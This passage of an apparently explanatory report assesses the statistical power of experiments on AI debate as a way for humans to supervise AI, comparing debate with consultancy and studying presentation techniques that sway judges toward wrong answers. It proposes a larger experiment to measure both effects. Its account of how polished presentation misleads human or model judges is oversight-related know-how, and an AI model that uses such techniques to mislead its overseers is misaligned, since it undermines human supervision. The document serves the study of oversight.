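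For the 84% and 74% accuracy that Michael and colleagues found with human advocates, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.134 + 0.192)/0.01, or about 256 judgments per group. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large, 5 points at around 80% accuracy, takes roughly four times as many judgments, or about 1,000 per group.

A finished study's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect it had an 80% chance of detecting, is 2.8 times its standard error.

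### The samples in the debate experiments

The table applies this to the human-judged comparisons of debate and assigned consultancy. It treats every judgment as independent, which is generous to the studies. Khan's 953 judgments are split roughly equally among four protocols, so 238 per protocol is approximate.

| Experiment | Debate judgments | Consultancy judgments | Minimum detectable gain (points) | Chance of detecting a true 10-point gain |
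|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | 154 | 96 | 15 | 46% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 87 | 76 | 18 | 35% |
| Khan and colleagues, static or interactive form | about 238 | about 238 | 10 | 83% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 448 | 448 | 9 | 88% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, main group | 92 | 80 | 21 | 26% |
| The same experiment, three debate groups pooled | about 320 | 80 | 17 | 36% |

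Only Khan's and Rahman's experiments were large enough to detect a 10-point gain reliably. Michael's experiment with human advocates had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a gain that size, and its result was only narrowly significant. The published error percentages imply that judges got 24 debates and 25 consultancies wrong, with a gap in error rates of 10.5 points before rounding. If judges had got one more consultancy right, the p-value would have risen from 0.04 to about 0.07.

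In the experiment on technology claims, the small consultancy group limits how small a gain the comparison can detect. Pooling the three debate groups more than triples the number of debate judgments, but lowers the minimum detectable gain only from 21 points to 17. Even with unlimited debate judges, the minimum would be about 16 points because there are only 80 consultancies.

### Why repeated judgments count for less

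The formula assumes that each judgment provides new information. Two people who judge the same question provide less than that, because if the question is unusually hard, both are likely to get it wrong. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of judgments per question, and ρ measures how alike judgments on the same question are. When ρ is 0, they are no more alike than judgments on different questions, and when it is 1, everyone gives the same verdict on a question, so only the first judgment adds information. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgments.

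Khan's study has 953 judgments on 47 questions, or about 20 per question. These are spread over four protocols, so when comparing one protocol with another, *m* is about 5 judgments per question for each protocol.

Khan and colleagues do not report ρ, but another of their analyses allows a rough estimate. When they combined up to six people's verdicts on the same question, weighting each by the judge's confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Six independent judges with 88% accuracy would reach almost 99% by simple majority. With ρ at 0.1 and a standard assumption about how difficulty varies between questions, they would reach about 96%. So 0.1 is a reasonable guess, although ρ may be somewhat higher if the confidence weighting raised accuracy.

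With *m* at 5 and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so 238 judgments are equivalent to about 170 independent ones. The chance of detecting a 10-point gain then falls from 83% to about 70%. Recruiting more judges for the same 47 questions would help only up to a point, because with ρ at 0.1, even an infinite number of judgments would be equivalent to no more than 470 independent ones.

This correction is probably too large for comparing protocols. Khan's team used the same 47 questions for debate and consultancy, so a question that is hard under both protocols lowers both accuracy rates and has little effect on the difference between them. Variation specific to one protocol still affects the difference, such as when a debater chooses poor quotations for one question. The loss of information is therefore between none and the full design effect.

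The same formula applies to repeated judgments by one person. Rahman's 68 judges completed an average of 8.8 debate sessions and 6.6 consultancies each. If we assume that ρ for the same judge is also 0.1, the chance of detecting a 10-point gain falls from 88% to about 70%.

Michael and colleagues checked the effects of repeated questions and repeated judges. They had only about 1.5 judgments per question in each protocol, and verdicts on the same question varied about as much as verdicts in general, so they lost little information by repeating questions. But their judges differed in skill, and the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. When they allowed for differences between judges, the p-value for human debate against human consultancy rose slightly, to 0.0487.

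The detective debates show how much the design effect can depend on what is being estimated. Liu and colleagues had 369 judges but only four stories, and accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.1. With about 92 judges per story, the design effect is about 10, so for estimating how accurate people are on detective debates in general, the 369 judges provide less information than 40 independent judges would.

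Repetition affects the estimate of the verdict shift much less, because a story's general lean towards one suspect largely cancels out. Repetition of individual debates still matters, because about five people read each altered version. If their responses to a technique had a ρ of 0.1, the interval around the 8.6-point shift would widen from 2.9–14.2 to about 2–15.

### Which technique works best?

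With all four techniques pooled, the detective experiment had a standard error of about 2.9 points. It could detect a shift of about 8 points with 80% power, so it was large enough for its main question.

The experiment was much too small to study each technique separately. With about 75 judges per technique, the standard errors are between 5.5 and 5.9 points, and the minimum detectable shift is roughly 16 points. If verbosity really shifted verdicts by 8.6 points, the experiment had about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant effect.

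The correction for testing four techniques further lowers the chance of a significant result. Liu and colleagues used the Holm method, which requires the smallest of the four p-values to be below 0.0125. A technique with a true effect of 8.6 points would meet that threshold about one time in six. Even if all four techniques had this effect, none would reach significance about half the time. The lack of a significant result for any single technique is therefore no reason to think that only some of them work.

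Ranking the techniques is harder still. The experiment could reliably detect a difference between two techniques only if one shifted verdicts by about 23 points more than the other, and the largest gap between the estimates was 4 points. An 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point shift for each technique would require about 265 judges per technique, or more than 1,000 in total, before any correction for multiple tests.

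### Why significant results tend to be too large

In a small study, only a large estimate can be statistically significant. In Michael's experiment, the threshold was about 10 points. If the true gain from debate were 5 points, the study would usually have found nothing significant, and any significant estimate in favor of debate would have been at least double the true gain. Over many repetitions, those significant estimates would average about 13 points. Even with a true gain of 10 points, they would average 14 or 15.

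This exaggeration appears when readers or journals pay attention only to significant results. Not every significant estimate is too high, and Parrish's early experiments were published even though they found no benefit from debate. But selective attention to significant results is a reason to think that Michael's 10-point estimate, taken alone, is more likely too high than too low. Khan's and Rahman's larger samples showed similar gains, which makes severe exaggeration less likely.

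The estimate of the verdict shift may be inflated in the same way. If the true average shift were 4 points, statistically significant estimates from experiments of this size would average about 7. Since both estimates may be too high, the difference between them could be too large or too small.

### Why a non-significant result is not a zero

When GPT-4 argued instead of people, Michael's judges did 2 points worse with debate than with consultancy. The 95% interval runs from about −15 to +10 points, so the data are compatible with either a large loss or the 10-point gain that other experiments found. It is also unclear whether debate works better with human debaters than with GPT-4. Debate's advantage over consultancy was almost 13 points larger with human debaters, but the interval for that difference runs from about −4 to +29.

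A similar problem affects the comparison between Rahman's two groups of judges. Debate's advantage was significant among judges with mainstream views (15.2 points) but not among skeptical judges (4.7 points), which does not establish that the groups responded differently. The advantages differ by 10.5 points, with an interval of about −2 to +23, and the interval would be wider if it accounted for repeated judgments by the same people.

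A study is evidence that an effect is small only if its interval excludes large effects. Elasky and colleagues include a power calculation for the two pairings of models in which debate had no detectable benefit. Their published intervals imply minimum detectable gains of about 3.3 and 4.6 points of macro-F1. The upper ends of the intervals are 3.7 and 3.1 points, so a gain of 10 points is very unlikely for those models and tasks. These null results are much stronger than Michael's with GPT-4.

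The puzzle experiments were less precise because they used only 120 puzzles, compared with 976 programming problems. The minimum detectable gains were about 12 and 14 points of macro-F1. Debate produced gains of that size in both puzzle pairings, but a moderate gain could easily have gone undetected.

### Comparing the gain with the shift

The simplest comparison is to subtract the 8.6-point shift from Michael's 10-point gain, which leaves 1.4 points. The standard error of the gain is about 4.9 if we work back from p = 0.04, or about 5.3 if we use the counts of verdicts. The standard error of the shift is about 2.9. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a standard error of about 6 for the difference, and the 95% interval is about −10 to +13 points with either figure for the gain.

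This calculation is rough because the two studies used different judges, questions and debaters. It also assumes the worst case for debate, in which the better-presented side is always wrong and presentation doesn't reduce accuracy in consultancy.

Two changes would improve it. One is to convert the shift into lost accuracy, as in the previous section. At 84% accuracy the loss is 5.2 points, with an interval of about 1.6 to 9.5. The other is to use all the experiments that compare debate with assigned consultancy before human judges, giving more weight to the more precise ones. With a ρ of 0.1 for repeated judgments and Michael's GPT-4 result included, the weighted average gain is about 9 points, with a standard error of about 2.

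| Comparison | Points of gain left | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Michael's gain minus the 8.6-point shift | 1.4 | −10 to 13 |
| Michael's gain minus the converted loss | 4.8 | −6 to 16 |
| Average gain minus the 8.6-point shift | 0.3 | −7 to 7 |
| Average gain minus the converted loss | 3.7 | −2 to 9 |

All four intervals include zero. The estimate in the last row is based on the most information and suggests that some of debate's advantage would probably remain, even in the worst case. But its interval is too narrow because it omits uncertainty about whether a technique that works in short detective stories would work as well elsewhere. The average gain also combines experiments whose true gains may differ.

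More experiments of the same kind would narrow these intervals but wouldn't remove that problem. If one group of researchers measures the gain and another measures the shift, any difference between the two numbers could be due to differences in the questions or the judges.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would measure both effects together, using the same questions in four conditions:

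| | Neutral wording | Wrong side presented better |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | A | B |
| Consultancy | C | D |

In A and C, advocates for both answers would write in the same plain style. In B and D, the experimenters would make the case for the wrong answer longer, more confident or better formatted, while keeping its evidence the same. If each letter stands for the judges' accuracy in that condition, then

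- A − C is debate's gain with neutral wording
- B − D is the gain that remains when the wrong side has the better presentation
- (A − B) − (C − D) is how much more accuracy debate loses to presentation than consultancy does

The comparisons require very different samples. With power of 80% and independent judgments, the numbers are:

| Comparison | True difference | Judgments per condition |
|---|---|---|
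| A − C | 10 points (84% against 74%) | about 256 |
| B − D | 5 points, at about 80% accuracy | about 1,000 |
| (A − B) − (C − D) | 5 points, at about 80% accuracy | about 2,000 |

Measuring the difference in losses takes the most judgments because it combines the errors of four accuracy rates. At 80% accuracy, each rate adds 0.16 to the numerator of the formula, so n = 7.84 × 0.64/0.0025, or about 2,000 judgments per condition and about 8,000 across all four.

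Even this might not be enough. The calculations in the previous section suggest that a push of the size seen in the detective debates would lower accuracy by about 4 points more in debate than in consultancy with Rahman's judges, and by only about 1 point more with Michael's. Detecting a 4-point difference would take more than 3,000 judgments per condition, and a 1-point difference about 50,000. But a designer who only wants to know whether debate still beats consultancy under unfavorable presentation can compare B with D, which takes far fewer judgments.

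An experiment with 8,000 judgments is large but feasible. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 across all phases of their study, which took judges more than a thousand hours. At the rates Liu and colleagues paid, $4.50 for about 15 minutes plus 50 cents for a correct verdict, 8,000 judgments at 80% accuracy would cost about $39,000 before any platform fees.

Finding enough questions may be harder than paying the judges. A person who has judged one question about a story knows too much to judge another, so Khan's team could use only one question per story and had 200 suitable questions for its human experiments. With 2,000 judgments per condition, each question would be judged ten times in each condition. At a ρ of 0.1 the design effect would be 1.9, although using the same questions in all four conditions would cancel some of the added variance.

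The experimenters would also have to keep judges from learning that the better-presented answer is always wrong. Otherwise, judges who see several debates and learn the correct answer after each one may start to vote against the polished side. Michael's judges received this kind of feedback, while Khan's received none after their initial training. The experimenters could have each person judge a single debate, as in the detective experiment, or mix in debates where the correct answer has the better presentation.

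The experimenters would also have to decide whether the opponent may respond to the altered case, which it could not do in the detective debates. A fair test of debate needs a version in which the opponent answers the altered text. The two versions of B would then differ in evidence as well as wording, and the experimenters would need both to measure how much the reply helps.

### What model judges can and cannot add

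The same experiment would be much cheaper to run with language models as judges. A model can judge one question under all four conditions without remembering the earlier versions, so each question serves as its own control. Suppose a change in wording alters 15% of verdicts in debate and lowers accuracy by 5 points. Detecting that loss would take about 460 questions, instead of about 1,000 judgments per condition from different people on different questions. If the change also altered about 15% of verdicts in consultancy, comparing the losses in debate and consultancy would take about 930 questions. Elasky's set of 976 programming problems would be just large enough.

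Collecting repeated verdicts from one model adds far less evidence than asking new questions. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of three GPT-4 Turbo verdicts on each debate, the error rate fell from about 21% to 17%. Three independent judges with the same accuracy would have reduced it to about 11%. The model mostly made the same mistakes each time, and adding more votes did not help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* analyzed more than 75,000 verdicts from models and 507 from people, but all of them concerned the same 100 pairs of statements, so they are much weaker evidence about debate on other topics than the same number of verdicts on different pairs would be.

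Even a precise result from model judges may not hold for people. The models in Khan's study were overconfident about debates on which people were underconfident, and formatting seems to sway some models much more than people. A technique might sway people but have no effect on a model, or the reverse.

Researchers could still use models to plan an experiment with people. They could use them to find out how much a technique's effect varies between questions, which determines how many questions the experiment needs. Models could also help identify changes in wording that are worth testing on people, as they did for the detective debates. The final 8,000 judgments would have to come from human judges if the aim is to learn how debate works with human supervision.
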